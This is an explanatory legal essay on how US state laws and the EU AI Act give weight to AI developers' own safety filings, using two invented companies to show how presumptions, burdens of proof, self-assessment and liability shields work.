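# When regulators accept AI developers' own safety documents as true

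## What it means to accept a safety filing as true

Most documents that regulators hold about the safety of AI systems come from the companies that build them. A developer tests its own model, decides which results to summarise, and publishes the summary or sends it to an agency. A filing is any safety document that a developer writes and publishes, submits or registers under a rule. Substantive review is an official or independent check of whether the claims in a filing are true, which takes much more work than checking that the form is complete. When nobody does this review, it matters how much legal weight the filing still has and who must prove it wrong.

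In an invented case, a developer called Larch releases a new model and files a report stating that the model gives no material help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon. A clerk at the agency checks that the report is complete and saves it, but nobody there tests the claim. Two years later, a university group runs a trial in which novices with access to the model get further in harmless practice tasks than novices without it. The group says Larch's claim is false. Larch stands by the claim and says the trial measured the wrong thing.

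### What developers file

Larch could have made its claim in several kinds of document, and the choice matters to anyone who later wants to attack it.

A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and known failings. A system card does the same for a whole product, including its safeguards. Larch's claim would probably take up a paragraph and a chart in its model card. California also requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, meaning one of the most powerful general-purpose models. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of a state law known as SB 53, requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took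 part. Because summaries are enough, Larch could comply without publishing its testers' questions or the model's answers. It could also black out passages to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it described and justified the redactions where possible and kept the missing text for five years.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In one, Larch would have to break its claim into steps and support each of them, such as that its testers were skilled enough to draw out the information the model can provide and that the test tasks resemble the hard parts of the real work. A critic can then challenge the weakest step. A declaration of conformity gives a critic far less to examine. The maker signs a statement that the product meets the legal requirements, and the statement need not mention biological weapons. A registry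 entry contains even less, just a few database fields recording who supplies a system and for what purpose.

### Five grades of weight

Once Larch has filed, what does it gain?

Accepting a safety filing as true may mean very little. At the lowest grade, mere notice, the public learns what Larch claims, and the claim has the same standing as any other statement by an interested party. SB 53 mostly provides for this kind of acceptance. A committee analysis in the California Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch", with transparency as the means of ensuring safety. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature said it aimed to increase transparency and conceded that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. Notice can still have legal consequences, because the Legislature also barred developers from making materially false or misleading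 statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. So even if the university group is right, Larch has not necessarily broken the law, since it can reply that its staff believed the claim and had reasonable grounds for it at the time.

Under default acceptance, people treat a filing as true because nobody has reviewed it and nothing on file contradicts it. No statute provides for this. The agency cites Larch's report in an annual survey, a hospital's lawyers cite the survey, and an insurer cites both. After two years the claim looks well established, but the only evidence for it is still whatever Larch did before release.

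A rebuttable presumption is a legal rule that a court takes a fact as established until the other side brings evidence against it. Somebody must first prove a basic fact, and the presumed fact follows from it. *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (O'Connor, 1994), a US Supreme Court opinion, mentions an example. If a coal miner has black lung disease and has worked at least ten years in the mines, the work is presumed to have caused the disease. For Larch, the basic fact would be that it filed a complete report on time, and the presumed fact would be that the model gives no material help with biological weapons. Ten years of coal dust has an obvious connection with black lung, but it is open to question whether filing a complete report on time is good evidence that the model gives no such help.

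Under deemed compliance, the law treats a developer as having met one duty because it did something else, regardless of evidence about the underlying facts. Under SB 53, for example, a developer that puts the required information in a system card or model card has met the duty to publish a transparency report. A developer can also meet its incident-reporting duty under SB 53 by declaring that it will follow a designated federal standard and then following it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). In Colorado, insurers that are subject to the state's insurance-algorithm law generally count as complying with its new law on automated decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Deemed compliance does not make a document's contents true, so Larch could meet the duty to publish by putting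 its claim in a system card and still breach the separate duty not to mislead.

Some US bills would create a liability shield, which protects a developer from liability if it meets stated conditions, such as publishing safety reports. With a shield, Larch could admit that its claim was wrong and still owe nothing, unless accuracy is one of the conditions. The grades are therefore ordered by how much legal protection they give, not by how much anyone believes the filing.

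### Who has to prove what

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present some evidence on a point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party who bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

O'Connor had to distinguish the two to decide a case about a widow's benefits. Michael Santoro hurt his back and neck at work, learned within a few months that he had nerve cancer, and died shortly afterwards. The judge who heard his widow's claim found the evidence on each side equally strong and awarded her benefits, because the Department of Labor resolved ties in favour of claimants. The Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three because, under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, whoever asks for an order bears the burden of persuasion unless a statute provides otherwise. The widow was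 asking for the order, so she bore that burden.

Now suppose a federal agency seeks an order against Larch in a hearing under that Act. Because the agency is seeking the order, it must produce evidence that Larch's claim is false and convince the judge. If the judge finds the university trial and Larch's own tests equally convincing, Larch wins. A rule presuming Larch's report true would add nothing in that hearing, since the agency would have to prove the claim false anyway.

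The presumption starts to matter when Larch is the party that has to prove something.

### What happens to a presumption when someone contests it

Suppose people injured in a laboratory accident sue Larch in federal court. The federal statute they sue under lets a developer avoid damages by proving that its model gives no material help with biological weapons. Larch bears the burden of persuasion on that defence, but the statute also presumes that a filed report is true. If the injured people introduce the university trial as evidence, what effect does the presumption still have?

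American lawyers have two standard answers, each associated with an evidence scholar. Under James Bradley Thayer's theory, the presumption only requires the other side to produce evidence. It disappears once there is evidence that could support a contrary finding, whether or not anyone believes that evidence. Under Edmund Morgan's theory, the presumption moves the burden of persuasion to the other side and the burden stays there, so the injured people would have to convince the court that Larch's claim is false.

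Congress had to choose between these when it enacted Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the general rule on presumptions in federal civil cases. The drafting committee wanted Morgan's version and rejected the bursting bubble, saying it gave presumptions too "slight and evanescent" an effect. The House of Representatives thought a permanent shift in the burden of persuasion went too far, and proposed that a contested presumption should survive as evidence for the jury to weigh. A Senate committee objected that a presumption is a way of dealing with evidence, not evidence itself. California had used something like the House rule for 93 years before repealing it. Congress adopted the Senate's version, under which a presumption requires the other side to produce evidence but leaves the burden of persuasion with the party who had it originally.

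The textbook chapter *Federal Rule 301* reports that courts and commentators regard this as essentially Thayer's view. It does not take much to make the presumption disappear. The other side needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the presumed fact untrue, and a competent university trial would surely provide it. Even then, Larch may still benefit, because the judge may tell the jury that it can infer the presumed fact from the basic one. The jury does not have to draw that inference, but it might reason, for instance, that companies seldom lie in documents when lying carries a penalty.

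In the lawsuit against Larch the two theories give these results:

| State of the evidence | Thayer (Rule 301) | Morgan |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody offers evidence against the report | Larch succeeds | Larch succeeds |
| The jury hears the trial and still thinks Larch's claim probably true | Larch succeeds | Larch succeeds |
| The jury finds the evidence even | Larch fails | Larch succeeds |
| The jury disbelieves the trial, but Larch has no test records left to show | Larch fails, unless the jury infers the truth of the report from the filing itself | Larch succeeds |
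| The jury thinks Larch's claim probably false | Larch fails | Larch fails |

So the choice of theory decides the case only when the evidence is evenly balanced. The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar point in *Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021). Shareholders suing over misleading statements benefit from a presumption that investors rely on the market price of a share. The Court held that this presumption puts the burden of persuasion on the defendant, despite Rule 301, because the Court's earlier decisions under the securities laws had put it there. It reasoned that if defendants could rebut the presumption with any competent evidence, the presumption would fail in almost every case. But it added that the burden would decide the outcome only in the rare case where the evidence is perfectly balanced.

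Evenly balanced evidence is probably rare in securities suits, because both sides can study the same share prices years later. Larch's suit looks different, because by the time of the dispute Larch may have withdrawn or changed the model, and its testers may have left. If the jury distrusts the university trial and Larch has no evidence of its own, neither side's evidence outweighs the other's, so the burden of persuasion settles the matter. The choice between Thayer and Morgan then determines whether damages are awarded.

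A legislature that wanted to presume filings true could pick either version. The California Legislature's *California Evidence Code* (2009) uses Thayer's for presumptions that only help a trial along, and Morgan's for those that serve a wider public policy, such as the stability of property titles or the security of people who entrust themselves to others. A presumption about AI safety reports could fall into either group, depending on whether the drafter wanted to spare developers paperwork or to let the public rely on the reports. If the statute didn't specify which, Larch and the injured people would have that to litigate as well.

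### True, properly done, or safe

A law can presume that the statement in Larch's report is true, that Larch followed the required testing process, or that its model is safe. One of these can be true while another is false. Larch might have followed its published procedure exactly but still reported something false, because its testers were bad at drawing out the model's abilities. Or the statement might be true and the model still dangerous, because the report covered only biology and the model is very good at breaking into hospital networks.

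Presumptions about process are familiar. The California Legislature requires courts to presume that officials regularly performed their duties, which in Larch's case would help to show that the clerk logged the report correctly. This presumption doesn't cover private developers. The nearest thing in AI law was in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which created a rebuttable presumption that a developer had used reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. It applied in enforcement actions by the attorney general, and only if the developer had complied with the act's duties, including documentation, and with the attorney general's rules. The act therefore treated compliance as grounds for presuming care, but didn't require anyone to accept the developer's documents as true. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in May 2026, removing the duty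 of care, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

Presumptions that a product is sound tend to rest on more than the maker's word. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1272* (2025), as introduced, proposed a rebuttable presumption, tied to an official certificate, that a property has no construction defect. Under the EU presumption of conformity, a product built to an official harmonised standard counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, and the maker does not write that standard alone.

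### Where the weight comes from

Few AI laws presume that a filing is true. SB 53's section on transparency reports contains no such presumption, and it doesn't require any agency to test what developers publish. Larch's report is accepted as true for its first two years mostly because no one reviews it.

An agency that wants an order against Larch needs evidence. O'Connor quotes a Senate report on the Administrative Procedure Act in which the committee insisted that an agency may not presume a business's conduct improper, except in licence applications and the like. An agency that has never tested the model has no evidence to bring. In an enforcement case, the ordinary burden of proof therefore leaves Larch in about the same position as a Morgan presumption would, though no legislature voted to give it one. But no rule obliges the agency to go on believing Larch, and it can commission a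 test of the model if it has the money, the staff and the access.

Outsiders are not much better placed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments of AI developers rely on public information and publicly accessible products. They are arguing for outside audits, so they have a position to defend, but they make the specific complaint that public material rarely shows the precise conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. The university group in Larch's case could run its own trial on the model that Larch sold, but it could not see what Larch's testers had asked the model before release or what they had left out of the report.

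## How EU law credits a provider's own assessment

Article 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, creates a presumption in favour of a company whose system conforms to an official technical standard. The presumption doesn't extend to the truth of the company's documents. The act calls the company a provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For most systems, the provider itself judges whether the system conforms.

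### A scheme made for ordinary products

Until the 1980s, the European Community tried to remove trade barriers by writing the technical details of each product into a directive. Every member state had to agree, so a directive could take many years to finish, and the product might have changed by then. In 1985 the Council, where the national governments vote, adopted a resolution called the New Approach. Legislators would now write only essential requirements, for example that a toy must not choke a child, and private standards bodies would supply the details. National authorities had to presume that a product made to those standards met the requirements. A maker could ignore the standards, but then it had to prove in some other way that its product met the requirements.

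In 2008 the EU turned the New Approach into the New Legislative Framework, a template for its product laws. The Product Compliance Institute (2025) counts 30 EU acts aligned with it. The framework includes a menu of conformity assessment procedures, from a maker checking its own work to a notified body examining every unit. Self-assessment was a reasonable choice for most goods, because few are dangerous enough to justify outside inspection before sale, and an authority that doubts a toaster's safety can buy one and test it. An AI tool that sorts people is harder to test that way, because its faults may show up only across thousands of cases.

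### A job screener, from design to sale

Suppose a company called Alder builds a tool that reads job applications, scores each applicant and gives the employer a ranked list.

Alder must first classify its tool. Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses, one of which is selecting job applicants, including by filtering applications. Alder compares the list with the purpose it intends for the tool. No authority takes part, and if Alder concludes that the tool is high-risk, it doesn't have to tell anyone yet.

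A high-risk system must meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Among other things, Alder must manage risks, use suitable training data, make human oversight possible and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The act doesn't give a figure, so Alder has to work out what is appropriate for a job screener.

Alder then records all this in the technical documentation, which covers the design, the training data, the tests and their results, and any standards it applied. Article 11, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the file to show that the system complies and to give authorities what they need to assess it. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form. Alder keeps the file for ten years and hands it over if an authority asks, but no authority has to read it before the tool goes on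 sale.

The conformity assessment comes next. For a job screener this is internal control, and *Annex VI* sets out the procedure in a few lines:

1. Alder verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for design, testing, data and so on, complies with Article 17.
2. Alder examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements.
3. Alder verifies that its development process and its monitoring after sale are consistent with the documentation.

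In the second step, Alder reads its own file to judge the tool. Annex VI doesn't require Alder to run new tests at this point or use a different team from the one that wrote the file. The third step might catch a test that Alder described but never ran, but it is much less likely to catch one that Alder ran badly, because the file would still match the process.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, an outside assessor called a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation for certain biometric systems, such as face recognition, and then keeps the quality system under surveillance. Article 43 prescribes internal control for all non-biometric uses in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. The Commission could extend outside assessment to more of these uses, as the German technology association VDE notes, but the Omnibus still lists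 biometrics as the only Annex III category that involves notified bodies.

Once Alder is satisfied with its own work, it signs an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47, which makes it solely legally responsible for the tool's compliance. The declaration is useful to an authority mainly because it identifies who is answerable. It adds no evidence of the screener's accuracy beyond what is in the supporting file. Alder also keeps the declaration for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

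Alder also attaches the CE marking, which can be digital for software. When a notified body takes part in an assessment, its identification number appears with the mark. Alder's mark has no number, but a buyer might still take it as a sign of official approval.

As the last step before sale, Alder registers itself and the tool in an EU database that the Commission maintains under Article 71. The entry describes the tool's purpose, inputs and basic logic, and includes copies of the declaration and the instructions for use. The public can read the entry, but it does not include the technical documentation. Alder fills in the entry itself, and the act does not require an official to approve it. Alder can therefore start selling the tool before anyone outside the company has read the documentation that justifies the sale, and the first official to read it may be one investigating a complaint.

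### What Article 40 presumes

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a recognised European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, the basic fact is that a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. The presumed fact is that the system meets the act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them.

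Suppose a standard required providers of job screeners to measure error rates separately for men and women, and set a maximum difference between the two rates. Alder reports in its file that it ran the test and that its tool passed. If that is true, an authority has to presume that the tool meets the part of the accuracy requirement that the standard covers, even if the authority's own experts would have chosen a different test. If Alder made the numbers up, the tool has not been shown to conform to the standard, so the presumption does not apply. Article 40 does not require the authority to take Alder's word that the report is true.

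The federal agency that challenged Larch's biology claim had to prove the claim false. In the EU, an authority can make a reasoned request for a provider to demonstrate that its system conforms, so Alder has to produce the evidence. The presumption reduces what Alder must prove, because it needs to show only that it followed the standard. If there were no standard, it would also have to persuade the authority that its own methods were good enough. The AI Act doesn't specify how much contrary evidence defeats the presumption, which leaves open the question that divided Thayer and Morgan. Even if a system complies with every requirement, an authority can act against it if it still presents a risk.

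Officials in this scheme review the substance of the standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether each standard accurately reflects the act before it publishes the reference. After that, it relies on providers to check their systems against the standard. Much therefore depends on who writes the standards and how. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took up that question with the Commission in late November.

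Article 42 contains a presumption that doesn't depend on a standard. If a provider trained and tested its system on data reflecting the setting in which people will use it, the act presumes that the provider has met the duty to take that setting into account in its data. The provider must prove almost the same thing that the act then presumes. The presumption would still help Alder if it had trained the screener on applications to French employers, sold it only in France, and could prove where the data came from.

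The Omnibus added a case of deemed compliance to the same article. A high-risk AI system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, is deemed to comply with the AI Act's cybersecurity rules too, as far as its declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. A maker can often sign that declaration without an outside assessor. One self-signed document can therefore count towards compliance with both laws, although the rule applies only if the product actually meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements.

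### While the standards are missing

By October 2026, only one harmonised standard was available and the rest were still in development. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed a deadline of April 2025 and then a later one, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated that month.

That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published the reference. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so a provider can comply fully and still sell a poor tool for screening job applicants.

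For high-risk systems, the presumption of conformity in Article 40 refers to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, while the duty to run a quality management system is in Section 3. The Omnibus did not change that wording, but it added a request for future standards that would give a presumption under both sections. Legislators apparently assume that the presumption covers quality management, though a court might have to decide whether the text supports that reading.

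Alder uses internal control whether or not there are harmonised standards. If there are none, its technical documentation must describe the solutions it chose instead, and Alder must defend those solutions without a presumption of conformity if an authority asks. The Commission could fill the gap by writing common specifications, which have the same legal effect as a harmonised standard.

A provider of biometric AI, such as face recognition, may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. The Omnibus keeps a similar condition for AI in some regulated products. Where product law lets a maker avoid outside assessment by applying standards, the maker must also have applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. This condition doesn't apply to a tool that screens job applications,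 so its provider can use internal control even when no standards exist.

The missing standards are also a main reason the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The Omnibus moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including job screening, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay formally covers classification, the requirements and the provider's duties, but not the articles on conformity assessment and registration. Those articles have little effect until the classification rule applies.

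Systems already on sale get further relief. If Alder sells its first screener in November 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it, or to later copies of the same type and model, until Alder significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A provider with a nearly finished product therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027 and to delay significant design changes afterwards.

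The Commission also plans to revise the 2008 framework. Its European Product Act would bring together new versions of that framework, the regulation on standards and the regulation on market surveillance. The AI Act relies on the standards regulation for how standards gain legal effect, and on the market surveillance regulation for many of the authorities' powers. In a reply to Parliament, the European Commission (2026) said it expected to propose the new framework and the new surveillance rules in the third quarter of 2026.

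Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reported on 10 September that a draft law, apparently part of this package, included liability for online marketplaces, a market surveillance fee and centralised enforcement. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a formal proposal since. All three measures concern policing products on the market, and none would require an official to read a file like Alder's before the product is sold.

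### Declaring a system not high-risk

Alder could avoid most of these steps if it concluded that its tool was not high-risk after all. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. At least one of four conditions must hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
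- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A tool that only sorts applications into folders by language would probably qualify, but Alder's ranking tool would not. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, an Annex III system is always high-risk if it profiles people, and EU data protection law defines profiling to include predicting someone's performance at work from their personal data. But Alder also makes that judgement itself, and it might describe its scores as preparatory work for a recruiter without ever considering whether they amount to profiling.

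The Commission was supposed to issue guidelines by February 2026 to make such decisions easier. It published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) in May, including a section on how providers assess themselves under what it calls the "filter".

A provider that uses the exemption must write down its assessment before sale and give it to an authority on request. It must still register the system. The European Commission's original Omnibus proposal sought to reduce the registration burden, and the final text does so by deleting two fields from the entry: the summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is on sale. The entry still names the condition the provider relies on. A journalist or a rejected applicant who looks up the tool can therefore learn that the provider claimed, say, a narrow procedural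 task, but not its reasons for the claim. Those reasons are in a document that only an authority can demand, and the authority now has less information for deciding which documents to demand.

The register also misses some systems. The duty to register applies to a provider that accepts its system is on the Annex III list but considers it exempt, so a provider that thinks its system was never on the list has nothing to register. If Alder marketed its tool as general office software and its customers used it to screen applicants anyway, the tool might never appear in the database.

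No rule presumes that a provider's claim to the exemption is correct, and an authority can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to get around the rules. Until an authority reclassifies the system, the claim has a larger effect than any declaration of conformity, because it frees the provider from requirements that it would otherwise have to meet and declare that it had met. This effect comes entirely from default acceptance, and an authority may never ask to see the document.

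### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Larch's model with the disputed biology claim falls under a different chapter of the act, which covers general-purpose AI models. If Larch used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, the act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Unless Larch rebuts this presumption with substantiated arguments, it must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

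A harmonised standard would give Larch a presumption that it had done these things. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models. Developers instead have the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Article 53 of the act lets a developer rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council state that these codes have limited legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity.

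The benefits of signing are therefore mostly practical. The Commission said in its 2025 guidelines that it would focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and that it might count their commitments in their favour when setting fines. A signatory knows in advance what the Commission will ask for, but has no assurance that the Commission will accept its answers.

Most of those answers go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which a signatory writes for each model with systemic risk. Larch's report would have to contain:

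- a description of the model, its capabilities and tendencies, how Larch trained it and how it expects people to use it;
- Larch's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, the safety margins it allowed, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- how it identified and analysed the risks, with the results of its evaluations and random samples of the inputs and outputs;
- the safety and security measures it took, and their limitations;
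- any reports from independent outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
- developments that have materially changed the risks, such as a new training method.

California would accept summaries of Larch's risk assessments, but under the Code, the Commission's AI Office would also get some of the questions Larch's testers asked the model and the model's answers, so an expert there could see whether the biology tests were any good. The university group still could not, because the Code requires a signatory to publish only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

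Larch must give the AI Office the report by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim report first. Neither the act nor the Code requires Larch to wait for the office's response or approval before release, and neither sets a deadline for the office to read the report.

The Code also requires some checking inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. This should make it harder for one product team to write the whole report unchallenged, but all of these people may still work for Larch.

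If Larch doesn't sign, the act requires it to show by other adequate means that it complies, and to submit those means to the Commission for assessment. The 2025 guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the developer's own measures with those in the Code. They also warn that a developer outside the Code may get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the developer works. The AI Office may therefore read a developer's documents more closely if the developer refuses to sign than if it signs. Meta declined to sign in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means how it meets the act's duties on transparency and copyright.

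## How US laws and bills use developers' safety reports

Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, no US state law on frontier models requires Larch to submit sample questions and answers from its biology tests to an official. The laws in California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on documents that the developer writes and publishes, but do not presume that those documents are true. Other measures offered developers who made a filing greater benefits, such as an exemption, a presumption of reasonable care or protection from lawsuits.

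### California

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers Larch's biology claim because its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

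Besides the transparency report for each new model, a large developer must publish a safety framework, which contains its rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. The Legislature listed the topics a framework must cover, such as the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, but left the content to the developer. Larch must follow the framework it publishes. A comparison of frontier AI laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework. Larch could therefore break the law by skipping a promised test on a harmless model, but comply while releasing a dangerous model if its framework is weak.

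Larch must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. SB 53 requires the office to review reports of critical safety incidents but not these summaries, and no official has to read the framework or the transparency report on Larch's website.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes lawmakers made to the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped yearly independent audits, which would have started in 2030 and checked documents like Larch's more closely. They also made the internal-use summaries confidential, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and excused false statements that a developer made reasonably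 and in good faith. Without audits or public summaries, fewer people can catch a false claim about internal use, and Larch would face a lower maximum fine if someone did.

Suppose Larch's staff sincerely believed the biology claim but had tested the model only with multiple-choice questions. A court might find it unreasonable to conclude from that test that the model gives no material help with a weapon. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, and would first have to find out how Larch ran the test, which a published summary might not show.

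### New York

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. Larch would publish a framework and transparency reports, and send internal-use summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The framework must describe "in detail" how Larch handles each topic. The office must review incident reports, which developers must file within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. It does not have to review the summaries, but it may pass them to other agencies and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

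Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. It lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but contains no safety claims or information about what the company's models can do.

In New York, a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can cost a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Like California, New York exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but neither state specifies who must prove that a statement qualifies. Missing test records would help the developer if the attorney general had to prove that the exemption didn't apply, but would hurt the developer if it had to prove that the exemption did.

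The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but New York's section on fines covers only large ones, and METR describes California's fines the same way. A company below the revenue threshold can break the rule without risking such a fine.

The act doesn't let injured people sue over a false report, but it doesn't protect Larch from other lawsuits. Its duties add to those in other laws, so Larch could file everything on time and still lose an ordinary negligence case.

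### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor from 1 January 2028. The law takes effect a year earlier, on 1 January 2027, when a large developer will need a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state. METR reports a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a statement or putting false information in it.

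Each year the auditor carries out a procedural audit, which checks whether Larch followed its stated process, not whether its model is safe. Neither the auditor nor Larch may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Larch must provide whatever the auditor reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read sensitive files on Larch's premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether Larch substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days Larch must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy.

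The audit could catch some problems with Larch's biology claim but miss others. If the framework promised tests by trained biologists and Larch used interns, the auditor should notice. The auditor might also notice if Larch invented a test, since there would be no records of it. But if the framework promised only a multiple-choice test and Larch ran one, the auditor would have no departure to report, even if the test showed very little. A hospital's lawyers might then read "substantially complied" as support for the biology claim, even though the auditor never assessed it.

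METR describes SB 315 as otherwise similar to SB 53, with similar fines for a developer that breaks its own framework.

### Exemptions and presumptions

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have given a developer's own judgement much more legal effect. Under the first version, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, a developer would have had to decide before training a very large model whether it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to create a weapon that could cause mass casualties. If it decided that it could, it would have been exempt from the bill's main safety duties, including writing a safety protocol and being able to shut the model down.

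The developer had to certify its conclusion, with reasons, to a new state office under penalty of perjury. Perjury is a felony in California, so a person who signed a knowingly false certificate risked prison, whereas SB 53 fines the company. A developer that made an honest mistake stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of discovering it and stopped operating the model until it met the duties it had skipped.

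This exemption resembles the one Alder might claim in the EU by declaring its job screener not high-risk. In both cases, the company's own conclusion frees it from the duties that would have produced most of the evidence needed to check that conclusion. Later versions of SB 1047 dropped the exemption, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Colorado's SB 24-205 kept developers' duties in place and gave those who complied a rebuttable presumption that they had used reasonable care. A developer of a high-risk system had to give its customers documents on the system's uses, training data, limitations and testing, and publish a statement on how it managed the risk of discrimination. The attorney general could demand the documents.

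A developer that gave customers a false document would probably have lost the presumption, because misinforming customers doesn't comply with a duty to inform them. The attorney general would still have had to discover the falsehood. A violation would have counted as a deceptive trade practice, with a fine of up to $20,000. No court applied the presumption, because Governor Jared Polis signed the repeal on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the act was due to take effect.

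The replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and similar matters. Davis Wright Tremaine expected it to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. If Alder sells its screener in Colorado, it must tell employers the tool's purpose, inappropriate uses, known limitations and types of training data. Employers are the main readers of these disclosures. The new law has no presumption of reasonable care.

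Alder's documents can still protect it. In a discrimination case, the court divides liability according to fault, and a developer generally isn't liable when a customer used the tool outside its intended or documented uses. If Alder's instructions forbid using the scores to set salaries and an employer does so anyway, Alder can cite those instructions in its defence. Alder therefore has a reason to forbid many uses, including some it expects customers to try.

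If the documents turn out to be wrong, only the attorney general can enforce the act, again by treating the violation as a deceptive trade practice. Until 2030, Alder would normally get 60 days to correct a curable violation before the attorney general could sue. The attorney general can skip that step if Alder broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

### Protection from lawsuits

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary. Early versions of the bill protected certified developers in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. That protection would have depended on the certifier's judgement, but the certifier would still have worked largely from information the developer supplied. METR's comparison of frontier AI laws, as updated on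 28 July 2026, did not include SB 813, and the two-year session in which McNerney introduced the bill has since ended.

Illinois's SB 3444 would have asked for much less. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would not be liable for such a disaster if it met these conditions:

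- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a transparency report when it released the model.

Suppose a terrorist uses Larch's model to make a pathogen that kills 150 people, and their families prove that the biology claim was false and that a competent test would have shown it. In an ordinary negligence case, that would be strong evidence against Larch. Under SB 3444, the families would also have to overcome the shield, and proving carelessness short of recklessness would not be enough to do so.

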